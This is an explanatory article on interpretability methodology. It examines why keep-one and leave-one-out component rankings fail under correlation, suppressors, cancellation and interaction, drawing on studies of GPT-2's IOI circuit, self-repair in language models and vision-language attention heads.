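Exact copies are an extreme case. To weaken the correlation, replace a₂ with

a₂ = ρu + √(1 − ρ²)t

where t is another vector of energy 1, orthogonal to the rest. The energy of a₂ stays at 1 and its correlation with a₁ is ρ. The table shows the fidelity, after compensation, of the pair that each method keeps.

| Correlation ρ | Best pair | Keep-one ranking | Leave-one-out ranking |
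|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 0.9 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.84 |
| 0.4 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 0 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

As ρ falls from 1 towards 0.5, the keep-one ranking's shortfall shrinks only from 0.35 to 0.27. Below ρ = 0.5 it drops to zero, because a₃ overtakes a₁ and a₂ in the ranking. The scores of a₁ and a₂ are each proportional to (1 + ρ)², while the score of a₃ is proportional to 2.25, so all three are equal at ρ = 0.5. The leave-one-out ranking recovers earlier, at about ρ = 0.87, where a₁ and a₂ overtake a₄.

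Neither threshold is a general rule. If a₃ were 1.1v instead of 1.5v, the keep-one ranking would already pick the wrong pair at correlations just above 0.1, though the loss there would be only about 0.06. In this example, weak correlation can change the order when scores are close, but only strong correlation leads to a large loss. At a correlation of 0.9, the general guarantee from Das and Kempe is only 5% of the best pair's fidelity, while the keep-one ranking achieves 65% here.

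### Marginal and conditional importance

Statisticians face a similar choice when they rank the variables that predict an outcome. A variable's *marginal importance* is how well it predicts the outcome alone. Its *conditional importance* is how much it improves a prediction that already uses all the others. Keep-one fidelity measures marginal importance, while the leave-one-out score with compensation measures conditional importance, because the remaining components adjust as a regression's coefficients do when an analyst refits it without one variable.

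*Disentangled Feature Importance* (Du, Roeder and Wasserman, 2026) shows that, for squared error, a variable's conditional importance equals the variation left in the best prediction once every other variable is known. If two variables are identical, knowing one determines the other, so both have zero conditional importance however strongly the outcome depends on them.

Du and colleagues also simulated an outcome equal to 5X₁ plus noise, with a second variable X₂ that is correlated with X₁ but has no effect of its own. At a correlation of 0.2, every measure they tried identified X₁ as the important variable. At 0.8, the conditional score of X₁ shrank. Its theoretical value, 25(1 − ρ²), falls from 24 to 9 as the correlation ρ rises from 0.2 to 0.8. The leave-one-out scores of a₁ and a₂ above contain the same factor, 1 − ρ².

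Variables that nearly duplicate each other can receive full credit, shared credit or almost none. In *Ultra-marginal Feature Importance*, Janssen, Guan and Robeva (2023) generated 1,000 observations of an outcome y = x₁ + x₂. They added a variable x₃ that was almost a duplicate of x₁, and an irrelevant variable x₄, then repeated the experiment 100 times. One might expect x₁ and x₂ to score equally, since they affect the outcome equally.

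In a comparison by Janssen and colleagues, two conditional measures gave the variables x₁ and x₃ almost no importance. One, which the researchers call ablation, compares the model's accuracy with and without a variable. The other shuffles a variable's values while preserving its relation to the other variables. Ordinary permutation importance, which shuffles the values without preserving that relation, split the credit between x₁ and x₃. Two measures designed to describe the data, including the researchers' own, kept x₁ roughly level with x₂ and also gave x₃ credit. Janssen and colleagues attribute these differences to purpose, saying that conditional measures suit variable selection, while full credit suits a scientist who wants to know which variables are related to the outcome.

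### Suppressor variables

The component a₂ in the cancellation example is a *suppressor variable*, which has no association with the outcome but improves the prediction by removing noise from another variable. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) gives nearly the same example. The two features are x₁ = z + η and x₂ = η, where z is the signal to be predicted and η is noise. x₂ alone predicts z no better than chance, but x₁ − x₂ equals z.

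Suppressors can occur in ordinary data. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, imagine a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure changes with age, a model may use age to correct the reading, which improves the prediction even though age alone is not informative about the disease.

Removing such a variable shows that the model uses it. Wilming and colleagues analyse a version in which the two features carry partly correlated noise. Setting the weight on x₂ to zero without refitting raises the squared error by α²c²s₁², where α is the model's weight on x₁, c is the correlation between the two noise terms and s₁ is the standard deviation of the noise in x₁. This leave-one-out score is above zero whenever the noise is correlated. But a measure based on each feature's covariance with the model's output gives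 x₂ exactly zero. The corresponding measure for components, the row sum of Q, is zero for a₂, so the multiplier αᵢ that Kashyap and colleagues estimate for image networks is zero too.

Haufe and colleagues regard the zero as correct. They object to explanation methods that give suppressors any importance, because a doctor might conclude that age is related to the disease, or a scientist might pursue a relation that doesn't exist. Their objection is reasonable when the question is about the world the data came from. But a circuit is supposed to show which parts of a network produce its output, and a score of zero is wrong for that purpose because the network in the example depends on a₂. Leaving a₂ out loses 0.72 of the output's energy even after the other components compensate.

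Chang and Chen (2025), in *Variable Selection Using Relative Importance Rankings*, tested how much a suppressor can disrupt a ranking. Three variables had coefficients of 5, and a fourth, the suppressor, had a negative coefficient chosen to make the variable's correlation with the outcome exactly zero. When the first three variables had a correlation of 0.9 with one another, the suppressor's coefficient was about −14.2, nearly three times the size of the other three. With 100 observations of ten variables, ranking by individual correlation with the outcome did not reliably find the suppressor.

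Other measures did better, including the Shapley value, which averages a variable's added value over every possible subset of the others. Applied to fidelity in the cancellation example, it gives scores of 0.44, 0.36 and 0.2, which identify the best pair. It also finds the best pair in the original redundancy example, where the two copies share the credit and score 0.31 each, behind a₃ with 0.35. But if a₃ is 1.2v instead of 1.5v, the copies rank first and second again, and keeping them gives a fidelity of 0.70 when another pair would give 0.96. Averaging over subsets makes the scores more informative, but top-k selection still adds them up as if the components were separate.

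Correlation doesn't always hurt the simple ranking. In another of Chang and Chen's simulations, the variables that mattered formed a correlated cluster with coefficients of the same sign. They raised one another's correlations with the outcome, and ranking by those correlations matched the more elaborate measures. The task was to recover every variable with a real effect. If the task had been to choose a few variables that together predict well, the same cluster could have caused the redundancy problem.

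### When every copy deserves credit

One defense of keep-one scores is that both copies of u should rank highly because each carries a large part of the output. Du and colleagues make this argument for correlated variables in general. They argue that conditional measures suit tasks such as selection and compression, where a second copy is unnecessary, but that someone interpreting a model may want to know every place where a signal appears. Like keep-one fidelity, their measure gives each of two identical variables credit for everything the pair explains.

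One application uses data on HIV's resistance to an antibody, with 832 features in 14 groups. The leading groups describe related parts of the virus, including the site where the antibody binds and positions that vary along with that site. A conditional measure may treat much of their shared signal as redundant. A biologist who took the resulting low scores to mean these groups were irrelevant would miss the most informative part of the virus.

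The argument also applies to neural networks. To erase a piece of information from a model, a researcher has to find every copy, so a method that gives duplicates a score of zero would be useless. A researcher who wants to know where the model represents a name would also want to see every head that carries it.

This defence justifies the scores but not using them to select components. Du and colleagues warn that a high score under their measure does not show that a variable is indispensable or belongs in a minimal set. A researcher who keeps k components, ablates the rest and presents the result as a circuit is selecting components, and a second copy of one takes a place that could have gone to another part of the signal. The defence also does not cover the cancellation example, where a₂ is necessary even though it carries none of the output's signal.

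### Cancellation inside a single score

Circuit researchers also use "cancellation" when a component's positive effects at some token positions can offset its negative effects at others when summed. This can happen even if the component is uncorrelated with all the others, because the opposing effects belong to the same component.

When Haklay and colleagues took absolute values before summing over positions, 12.1% of the top 10% of edges on the IOI task changed. They also found an opposite distortion, in which an edge with small effects at many positions can outrank one with a large effect at a single position. Ranking edges by their largest effect at any position, instead of the sum of their absolute effects, changed 17.5% of the top 1%.

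*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) measured how much of the total attribution cancels when signed scores are added over positions. Across five models, the share was between 7% and 13%. Between 64% and 74% of the attribution was at the position where the model makes its prediction, which may have left little at other positions to cancel. Even a small amount of cancellation can affect a ranking if it is concentrated in a few important edges.

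The timing of the summing also matters. *DifFRACT* (2026) traces circuits in image-generating diffusion models and sums each feature's effects over positions to make its graphs readable. It selects features before summing, because a feature whose effects cancel might otherwise be left out. It also keeps maps of where each feature is active, since the summed score doesn't show this.

Scores can cancel across prompts as well as positions. *AtP\** (2024), which develops a variant of attribution patching, measures this with a *cancellation ratio*:

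1 − |sum of effects| / (sum of |effects|)

If a component has effects of +3 on one prompt and −2 on another, the effects sum to 1 and their sizes sum to 5, so the ratio is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. The researchers report that effects often cancel across prompts, and they average the sizes of the effects to avoid this.

A signed sum is the right estimate of an edge's total effect on a prompt's logit difference when a researcher removes the edge at every position at once, because its positive and negative effects then offset each other. Absolute values help when the circuit can keep the edge at some positions and drop it at others. Across prompts, a signed average is right for measuring the model's average performance, but it hides the damage to individual answers. If a head adds 3 to the logit difference on half the prompts and subtracts 3 on the other half, its average effect is zero, yet removing it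 changes the logit difference on every prompt.

Neither choice fixes the cancellation example. If u, v and w are orthogonal at every position, the inner product of a₂ with the output is zero at each position as well as in the sum, so no positive and negative values cancel across positions. The score is zero because a₁ contains the opposite of a₂, and only testing the two together can show that the layer needs both.

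## Is correlation the same as interaction between components?

Two components *interact* if the effect of removing both differs from the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. Correlation depends only on the components' contributions, whereas interaction also depends on what the researcher measures. The same two components can therefore interact under one measure and not under another.

### Under squared error, the two coincide

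Without compensation, removing components i and j together costs 2qᵢⱼ more than the two separate removals add up to, so

interaction of i and j = 2qᵢⱼ

The off-diagonal entries of Q are therefore the pairwise interactions, up to a factor of two. There are no interactions among three or more components, because squaring a sum produces only products of two terms. In a layer of 100 components, the effect of removing any set can be calculated from the effects of removing each of the 100 components alone and each of the 4,950 pairs.

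This identity fails when components compensate for each other. Suppose a layer's output is the sum of three copies of u, a vector with energy 1. If one or two copies are removed, the remaining ones grow enough to keep the output at 3u. Removing all three loses the whole output, which has energy 9. The pairwise interactions are therefore zero, even though qᵢⱼ = 1 for every pair, and the entire loss is an interaction among all three copies.

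### Under a linear measure, correlation is harmless

Suppose two heads each add 2 to the logit difference on every prompt, so that their effects are perfectly correlated. Removing one lowers the mean logit difference by 2, and removing both lowers it by 4, so they don't interact. If the researcher instead measures the squared change in the logit difference, removing one gives a value of 4 and removing both gives 16, so the same heads now have an interaction of 8.

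Layer normalisation aside, components' contributions are guaranteed to add up only in what they write directly to the final residual stream. An early head also changes what later layers add, so its effects may not add up with those of other heads, even when the output measure is linear.

### Uncorrelated components can interact

Suppose two components write independent numbers x₁ and x₂ to a layer's output, and each number is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The layer's output is s = x₁ + x₂, and q₁₂ = 0, so the conditions of the theorem by Kashyap and colleagues hold exactly. The next layer computes s²/2 − 1, which equals x₁x₂ because x₁² and x₂² are both 1. The network's task is to output this product, which shows whether the two signs agree. This is the XOR ("exclusive or") problem with the answer reversed, because XOR tests whether two inputs differ.

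We can score the network by multiplying its output by the right answer and averaging over inputs. The intact network scores 1. If we replace x₁ with zero, s is +1 or −1 and the network always outputs −1/2. The right answer is +1 for half the inputs and −1 for the other half, so the average score is 0. Removing x₂ instead, or removing both, also gives an average of 0. Each individual removal lowers the score by 1, and so does the joint removal, so the interaction is 1 − (1 + 1) = −1 even though the components are uncorrelated.

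This can make a keep-one ranking badly misleading. x₁ and x₂ each score 0 alone, so a third component that writes a guess straight to the output and is right 60% of the time ranks first, with a score of 0.2. The best pair is still x₁ and x₂, which together are always right.

### The two best measurements may not be the best pair

Pattern recognition researchers met this problem in the 1960s when choosing measurements for classification. Kuncheva, Whitaker and colleagues (2012), in *Pre-Selection of Independent Binary Features*, credit Elashoff and colleagues (1967) with showing that the two best independent measurements might not form the best pair. Toussaint (1971), in *Note on optimal selection of independent binary-valued features for pattern recognition*, gave a counterexample to the idea that the best set must contain the best single measurement. Cover made the general point in the title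 of a 1974 paper, *The Best Two Independent Measurements Are Not the Two Best*.

An example credited to Toussaint reverses the ranking completely. A vet, for instance, might have to tell apart two equally common diseases, A and B, using signs that an animal either has or lacks.

| Sign | Frequency in disease A | Frequency in disease B | Error rate alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90% | 10% |
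| 2 | 5% | 80% | 12.5% |
| 3 | 1% | 71% | 15% |

Signs 1 and 2 are the best individually, but using them together gives an error rate of 8.25%, the highest of any pair. Signs 1 and 3 give 6.9%, and signs 2 and 3, the two weakest individually, give 5.9%.

With any of these pairs, the vet does best to diagnose B if either sign is present. This rule misses a case of B only if both signs are absent, so the two miss rates multiply, while the false-alarm rates roughly add. Most errors with signs 2 and 3 are missed cases of B. Used alone, they miss 20% and 29% of cases, but used together they miss only 5.8%. Sign 1 gives a false alarm in 10% of animals with disease A, and adding a second sign can't remove those false alarms.

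In these examples, "independent" means independent among animals with the same disease. Because signs 1 and 2 both track the disease, their correlation across all animals is about 0.61. The classical results therefore don't meet the theorem's condition, but they show that independent errors aren't enough to make a ranking reliable. Ranking also fails in the product example, which fully meets the condition.

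These examples also don't use squared error as the measure. In linear regression, which minimises squared error, the share of variance that uncorrelated predictors explain together is the sum of the shares they explain individually. Hamilton (1987), in a note subtitled *Correlated Variables Are Not Always Redundant*, quotes this rule from a textbook and shows that it can fail badly when predictors are correlated. In one example, two variables each have almost no correlation with an outcome but together explain it completely.

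Cover and Van Campenhout showed in 1977 that scores for single measurements generally guarantee little about how well sets of measurements perform. We can rank all the possible sets by the error rate of the best possible classifier in any order we choose, and some distribution of the data will produce that ranking, as long as adding a measurement to a set never raises its error rate.

Typical losses are smaller than these worst cases suggest. In *Selection Of Independent Binary Features Using Probabilities*, Kuncheva, Hoare and Cockcroft (2005) generated 50 random problems for each number of classes. Each problem had 20 signs that were independent within each class. With three classes, the two individually best signs gave an average error of 22.7%, compared with 16.8% for the best pair. With ten classes, the figures were 70.6% and 66.8%.

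### Interaction inside a patching score

Activation patching raises the same issue, because a component's score depends on the state of the rest of the model. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) analyses this with causal mediation analysis, which epidemiologists use to study how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate step. In a language model, the treatment is the change from a corrupted prompt to a clean one, and the intermediate step is a component.

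Their method compares four runs of the model: clean, corrupted, noised and denoised. If each name stands for the metric in that run, such as the logit difference, then

NIE = clean − noised

PIE = denoised − corrupted

INT = clean − denoised − noised + corrupted

Substituting the definitions of the *natural indirect effect* (NIE), the *pure indirect effect* (PIE) and the *mediated interaction* (INT) gives NIE = PIE + INT. A noising experiment therefore measures the component's effect in an otherwise corrupted model, plus the amount by which that effect changes when the rest of the model is clean.

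INT can be almost as large in magnitude as PIE. In GPT-2 small, head 9.9 copies the right name to the output on the IOI task. Its PIE is 2.575, the highest of all 144 heads, but its INT is −2.281. Its NIE, the sum of the two, is only 0.294, which ranks 12th.

### Interaction as curvature

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also prove where INT comes from. Let δ_M be the change in the component's output between the corrupted and clean prompts, and let δ_B be the change in the rest of the residual stream at that point. Then

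INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

Here H̄ is the average *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives of the metric with respect to the stream. It measures how the metric curves between the four runs. INT is zero if δ_M or δ_B is zero, or if the metric is linear over the region between the runs. Its size is at most the product of the lengths of δ_M and δ_B and the greatest curvature in that region, so it tends to grow as the clean and corrupted prompts become less alike.

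Q records the average of the inner product aᵢᵀaⱼ, while the formula for interaction puts the curvature matrix between the two vectors. For squared error, the Hessian is twice the identity matrix, so with a baseline of zero, the interaction between two components is 2aᵢᵀaⱼ, which averages to 2qᵢⱼ. For a linear measure, the Hessian is zero and so is the interaction.

For other measures, curvature can make perpendicular contributions interact. The curvature can also vary from input to input, as it does in the product example. The score there is x₁x₂(s²/2 − 1), and its second derivative with respect to s is x₁x₂, so the interaction on each input is x₁ · x₁x₂ · x₂ = 1. The product x₁x₂ averages to zero over all inputs, but the curvature changes sign whenever the product does, so the interaction does not cancel across inputs.

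### From single scores to sets

Another theorem in the same paper applies when a researcher ablates a whole set of components at once:

loss = (sum of single NIEs) + (sum of pairwise interactions) + (sum of three-way interactions) + …

The sum continues up to the interaction among all members of the set. Ten heads have 10 single effects, 45 pairwise interactions and 968 interactions among three or more heads. A leave-one-out ranking uses only the 10 single effects. The 968 higher-order interactions are zero under squared error without compensation, but in general any of them may matter.

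A pairwise term is the change in one component's NIE once the other has been ablated. Its sign is the opposite of INT's. If two components work only together, each has a positive INT because it needs the other to have an effect. Their pairwise term is negative because, once the first is ablated, ablating the second does no further damage.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured such a term for two MLP blocks in GPT-2 small, using prompts like "The war lasted from the year 1517 to the year 15", which the model should complete with a number above 17. Ablating MLP 1 alone lowered the logit difference by 0.374, and ablating MLP 2 alone lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, so adding the separate effects underestimates the joint effect by 0.216.

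A much larger interaction appears between the 26 heads of the IOI circuit and the 118 heads outside it. Ablating the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Ablating the outside heads lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was already ablated. The outside heads therefore help or hurt the model depending on whether the circuit is working, so no single number could describe their importance in both cases.

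### How much does interaction change a ranking?

If INT were always zero, noising and denoising would give every component the same score. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared the two rankings in several settings.

| Setting | Rank correlation of NIE and PIE |
|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | 0.996 |
| IOI, corrupted by replacing tokens with similar ones | 0.919 |
| IOI, corrupted by using three unrelated names | 0.509 |
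| IOI in GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |

Interaction was also nearly absent in 99 of 129 programs tested with Tracr, a tool that compiles a human-written program into a transformer. This is weak evidence about trained models, because a compiler can give each component a separate function and nothing in training encourages that separation.

The two IOI corruptions show that a correlation can be high partly because the experiment leaves part of the mechanism untested. With three unrelated names, no name in the corrupted prompt occurs twice, so the experiment reveals the heads that detect repetition, which contribute almost entirely through INT. Replacing tokens with similar ones makes INT fall sharply and brings the two rankings close together. But the NIE ranking then leaves all four of the circuit's induction heads, which help detect the repeated name, out of the top 26, whereas one of them ranks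 second with three unrelated names.

A component with a small INT can also have large pairwise interactions, because INT compares the component with the rest of the model as a whole. Head 10.2, a backup head, has an INT of only −0.07, yet ablating the main name-copying heads increases its effect from 0.05 to 0.31.

### What each ranking misses

The IOI circuit works in stages. Duplicate-token, previous-token and induction heads detect that "John" occurs twice. S-inhibition heads use this information to make later heads attend less to "John", and name mover heads copy "Mary" to the output. Negative name movers make "Mary" a less likely output. The table gives results for one or two heads of most kinds, using the three-name corruption. Ranks are out of 144.

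| Head | Role | PIE (rank) | NIE (rank) | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 (1) | 0.294 (12) | −2.281 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 (2) | −0.473 (142) | −1.558 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | 1.214 (1) | 1.236 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 (19) | 1.082 (2) | 1.062 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate token | 0.000 (63) | 0.544 (5) | 0.544 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 (144) | −1.249 (144) | 0.365 |

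Ranking by PIE, which is NIE minus INT, replaces the mistakes of the NIE ranking with different ones. All nine of the circuit's duplicate-token, previous-token and induction heads are in the top 26 by NIE, but only one of them, head 5.5, is in the top 26 by PIE. The other eight detect the repeated name, but the rest of the model can't use that signal in a corrupted run, so restoring them one at a time has almost no effect.

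The NIE ranking is wrong in the opposite direction for the heads that copy names, placing them too low. Head 9.6 falls from 2nd to 142nd, and the four backup heads that behave most like name movers fall from ranks between 4th and 12th to ranks between 15th and 128th.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured interaction, not Q, so these results don't show that the heads' contributions are correlated. Many of the interactions have a different explanation. S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 use information from induction head 5.5, so ablating one changes what the other can do. They could interact this way even if the vectors they write were always perpendicular. A ranking of heads across layers could therefore fail even if every off-diagonal entry of Q were zero.

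### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, classify these dependencies by treating parts of a circuit as logic gates. A gate consists of a receiving component and the components that send it information:

- In an **AND gate**, the receiver has an effect on the output only if every sender is active.
- In an **OR gate**, one active sender is enough.
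- In an **ADDER gate**, each active sender increases the receiver's effect.

The table shows what happens in an idealised gate with two senders. Each test patches one sender at a time.

| Gate | Loss from removing one | Loss from removing both | Interaction | Noising detects | Denoising detects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 1 | −1 | Both senders | Neither |
| OR | 0 | 1 | +1 | Neither | Both senders |
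| ADDER | 1 | 2 | 0 | Both senders | Both senders |

The product example behaves like an AND gate because removing either component destroys the score. Labels like "AND" describe how a network responds to ablation, which may differ from the logical function it computes.

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the AND case with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron then combines the two words to produce the answer. If every word in the corrupted prompt is random, noising finds both words, the head, and the neuron. Denoising finds only the neuron, because restoring the head still leaves the wrong word in place of "Peace".

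Chen and colleagues label edges by running a circuit-discovery method once with noising and once with denoising, then comparing the results. An edge found only with noising belongs to an AND gate, one found only with denoising belongs to an OR gate, and one found with both belongs to an ADDER gate.

They checked the labels on IOI in GPT-2 small by removing one or two edges into the same receiver and measuring the change in output probabilities. For AND gates, removing two edges did about as much damage as removing one. For OR gates, removing one edge did little. For ADDER gates, removing two did much more damage than removing one. This is good evidence that the labels capture real differences, because the test removes pairs of edges and the labels come from separate scores.

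Chen and colleagues report that attribution patching with noising misses OR gates entirely. It scores each edge in the intact model, where either sender is sufficient and so neither is necessary. A method that removes edges one after another can find some OR-gate edges, because once it has removed one sender, the other becomes necessary. Keeping one sender is enough for faithfulness, which may explain why circuits found by noising alone can pass the usual test while leaving out the other sender.

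A researcher can see the missing half by removing the circuit from the model instead of keeping it. Chen and colleagues compared circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges found by noising alone with combined circuits of the same size, found by both tests. Removing the combined circuits did more damage on all three tasks, and the difference was largest for attribution patching. The combined circuits were about as faithful as those found by noising alone.

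OR gates mostly received edges from heads with the same function, while AND gates combined heads with different functions. Heads with the same function seem more likely to make similar contributions, so correlation and interaction probably occur together most often in OR gates, as in the redundancy example. There is less reason to expect correlation between the heads feeding an AND gate, even though they interact just as strongly.

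It's hard to say how common each kind of gate is. Removing edges one at a time gave nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER edges, while optimising all edges together gave far more ADDER edges. The labels also depend on how many edges each test keeps. If noising keeps many more than denoising, some ADDER edges will appear only in the noising circuit and be mislabelled. Chen and colleagues reduce this problem by keeping about the same number of edges in both circuits.

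Some interactions don't fit any of the three gates. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found negative pairwise terms for all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and a head that helps detect the repeated name, as expected for an AND gate. But the terms between S-inhibition heads and negative name movers were all positive. Ablating S-inhibition head 8.6 halved the harm done by negative name mover 10.7, changing its NIE from −1.25 to −0.62. Both kinds of partner have a positive INT, so we can't tell from their individual scores whether a head needs S-inhibition in order to help or in order to do harm.

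Chen and colleagues name XOR gates as another limitation. Suppose a receiver is active only when exactly one of its two senders is active. Changing either sender alone changes the receiver, whether the other is on or off, so noising and denoising both detect both edges, and the method labels them as an ADDER gate. But changing both senders leaves the receiver unchanged, whereas in a true ADDER gate it would have twice the effect of changing one.

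## Do real language models show this problem?

Yes, and the best-documented case is the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. The heads that contribute most to the right answer score low when researchers ablate them one at a time, because other heads make up for the loss. Other language models also compensate for ablated heads, though the amount varies widely from head to head. Most of this evidence shows that components interact, not that their contributions are correlated.

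### Name movers and their backups

Wang and colleagues began by looking for heads that write directly to the logits. Three heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, strongly raised the score of the right name. These "name movers" attend to "Mary" from the last position in the sentence. To check that they copy whatever name they attend to, the researchers passed a name's representation through each head's output weights and looked at the five highest-scoring tokens. The name was among them more than 95% of the time for all three heads, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

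The two negative name movers attend to names in the same way. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads help the model hedge, since training penalises confident mistakes heavily.

The researchers then knocked out all three name movers together to see if they had missed any similar heads. The logit difference fell by only 5%. They repeated their search in the damaged model, picked the eight heads that now had the largest direct effect on the output, and called them *backup name movers*. In the intact model, only four of the eight closely resembled name movers. Two copied both names equally, and the other two copied "John".

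A faithfulness test would not have revealed the backup heads. A smaller circuit without backups or negative name movers came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, while the published 26-head circuit came within 0.46. The small circuit's shortcoming appeared only when the researchers removed whole classes of heads from both it and the full model. The full model then performed much better because it still had its backups.

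### What the knock-outs cost

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the same heads again in *Conditional Co-Ablation* and compared the effect of ablating heads jointly to the sum of their individual effects. They used zero ablation and one sentence template, whereas Wang and colleagues used mean ablation and 15 templates, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable. The intact model's average logit difference was 2.57.

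| Heads ablated | Sum of separate losses | Joint loss | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.9 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.8 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 | 1.9 |

The separate losses predict the joint loss fairly well within each group, but not between the groups. Ablating the backups causes a loss of 0.30 when the name movers are intact, but 1.02 when the name movers have already been ablated.

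A leave-one-out ranking therefore undervalues both groups. The three name movers write 2.52 of logit difference directly to the output, almost as much as the model's whole margin, but the losses from removing each one separately add up to only 0.30. The ranking undervalues the eight backups even more. When Gong and colleagues ranked the other 141 heads by how much ablating each one changed the model's output, none of the backups was in the top 20.

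The researchers also tracked where the logit difference came from before and after they ablated the name movers.

| Direct contribution to the logit difference | Intact model | Name movers ablated |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| 8 backups | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |

The eight documented backups nearly tripled their contribution, a gain of about 1.1. The other 133 heads gained about 1.2, so the backups supplied only about half of the compensation. The rest may come partly from the negative name movers, which are among the 133. If they suppress a name that earlier heads have already promoted, they have less to suppress once those heads are removed.

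Gong and colleagues tested whether the backups' response protects the answer by ablating the name movers while holding the backups at their outputs from the intact model. Holding the backups fixed lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. Holding eight random heads fixed lowered it by 0.27 on average, but the result varied so much between samples that the comparison is only moderately strong evidence. A second test is more convincing. The average loss from ablating a backup was 0.046 with no name movers removed and rose to 0.059, 0.083 and 0.102 as the researchers removed one, two and then three, while the loss from ablating a random head stayed at or below 0.02.

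### The Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues suspected that backups came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so favours spare capacity. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation in a language model trained without dropout. They tested a 7-billion-parameter model with the design of DeepMind's Chinchilla on prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport a given athlete plays.

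They measured each layer's importance in two ways. The *direct effect* is how much the layer's own output raises the logit of the model's top answer. The *total effect* is how much that logit falls when the layer is ablated and everything after it runs as usual. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because ablation removes the direct effect and may also disrupt later layers. The two measures were only weakly correlated except in the late layers.

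Later layers had changed their outputs in response to the ablation. In one example, when McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed much more to the answer than before. Late MLP blocks, which usually push against the leading answer, also pushed less. They describe these layer-by-layer examples as "largely anecdotal", but they computed the mismatch between the two measures using every prompt in the dataset.

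The compensation was usually partial, so ablating a layer still did some damage on average. The result also shows that compensation can occur without dropout, though dropout may still have encouraged backups in GPT-2.

### Single heads on ordinary text

An attention layer is a large thing to remove, and factual prompts are a narrow test. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual heads on ordinary text instead. For Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, they used a million tokens from the dataset that had trained it. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text and recorded the logit of the correct next token. Their measure is

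self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head's direct effect is 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has repaired 0.3.

Rushing and Nanda found that many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, across several model families and sizes. Self-repair was rarely complete, and the share of a head's effect that it restored differed from head to head. Even for a single head, the share varied greatly from token to token. This variation matters more for ranking than the self-repair itself, because if every head lost the same share, ablation would understate all the scores but leave their order intact. On some tokens the model overcorrected, so that removing a helpful head raised the logit of the right answer. In Pythia-410M, at least one head with a large direct effect showed no clear relation between that effect and the damage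 from ablating it.

### Repair by rescaling

Some of this repair involves no backup at all. Layer normalisation divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length, so if ablating a head makes the stream shorter, everything left in it counts for more. Rushing and Nanda write the effect of ablating a head in the last layer as

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

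where S and S′ are the divisors before and after ablation. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15 and the head's direct effect is 0.5. If ablation removes that effect and shrinks the divisor by about 2%, so that S/S′ = 1.02, the change is 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. More than half of the loss disappears although no other component has changed its output.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling may account for about 30% of self-repair. The type of ablation affects how often rescaling happens. On the 2% of tokens where one last-layer head in Pythia-160M had its largest direct effects, the divisor shrank 91% of the time under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. A low leave-one-out score can therefore come partly from the ablation method.

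Rescaling explains little of the backup behaviour on IOI. When Gong and colleagues fixed the divisors at their original values, the backups kept 81% of the extra importance they gain when the name movers are ablated.

### Many small contributions in vision-language models

A single ablation can also miss a component's importance because the researcher counts only changed answers. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) studied models that take both images and text. They showed each model an object in the wrong colour, such as a blue strawberry, and asked what colour that object usually is. They kept only the cases in which the model correctly answered "red" to that question and "blue" when asked about the picture.

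They used activation patching to identify a small group of heads in each model that favour the remembered colour. They then zeroed these heads, separately and together, and counted how often the answer flipped to the colour in the image.

| Model | Heads in group | Answers flipped by whole group | Answers flipped by best single head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL 3B | 9 | 84.9% | 41.1% |
| Qwen-VL 7B | 21 | 68.4% | 9.4% |
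| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 24 | 75.0% | 26.2% |
| PaliGemma 3B | 8 | 95.9% | 58.7% |
| PaliGemma 10B | 12 | 88.7% | 18.1% |

In Qwen-VL 7B, 85.5% of the answers that the whole group of heads flipped could not be flipped by any single head. In PaliGemma 3B, the figure was only 35.3%, mainly because one head, 15.7, accounted for most of the group's effect. A researcher who scored heads individually by flipped answers would find head 15.7 in PaliGemma 3B but could easily dismiss the whole group in Qwen-VL 7B.

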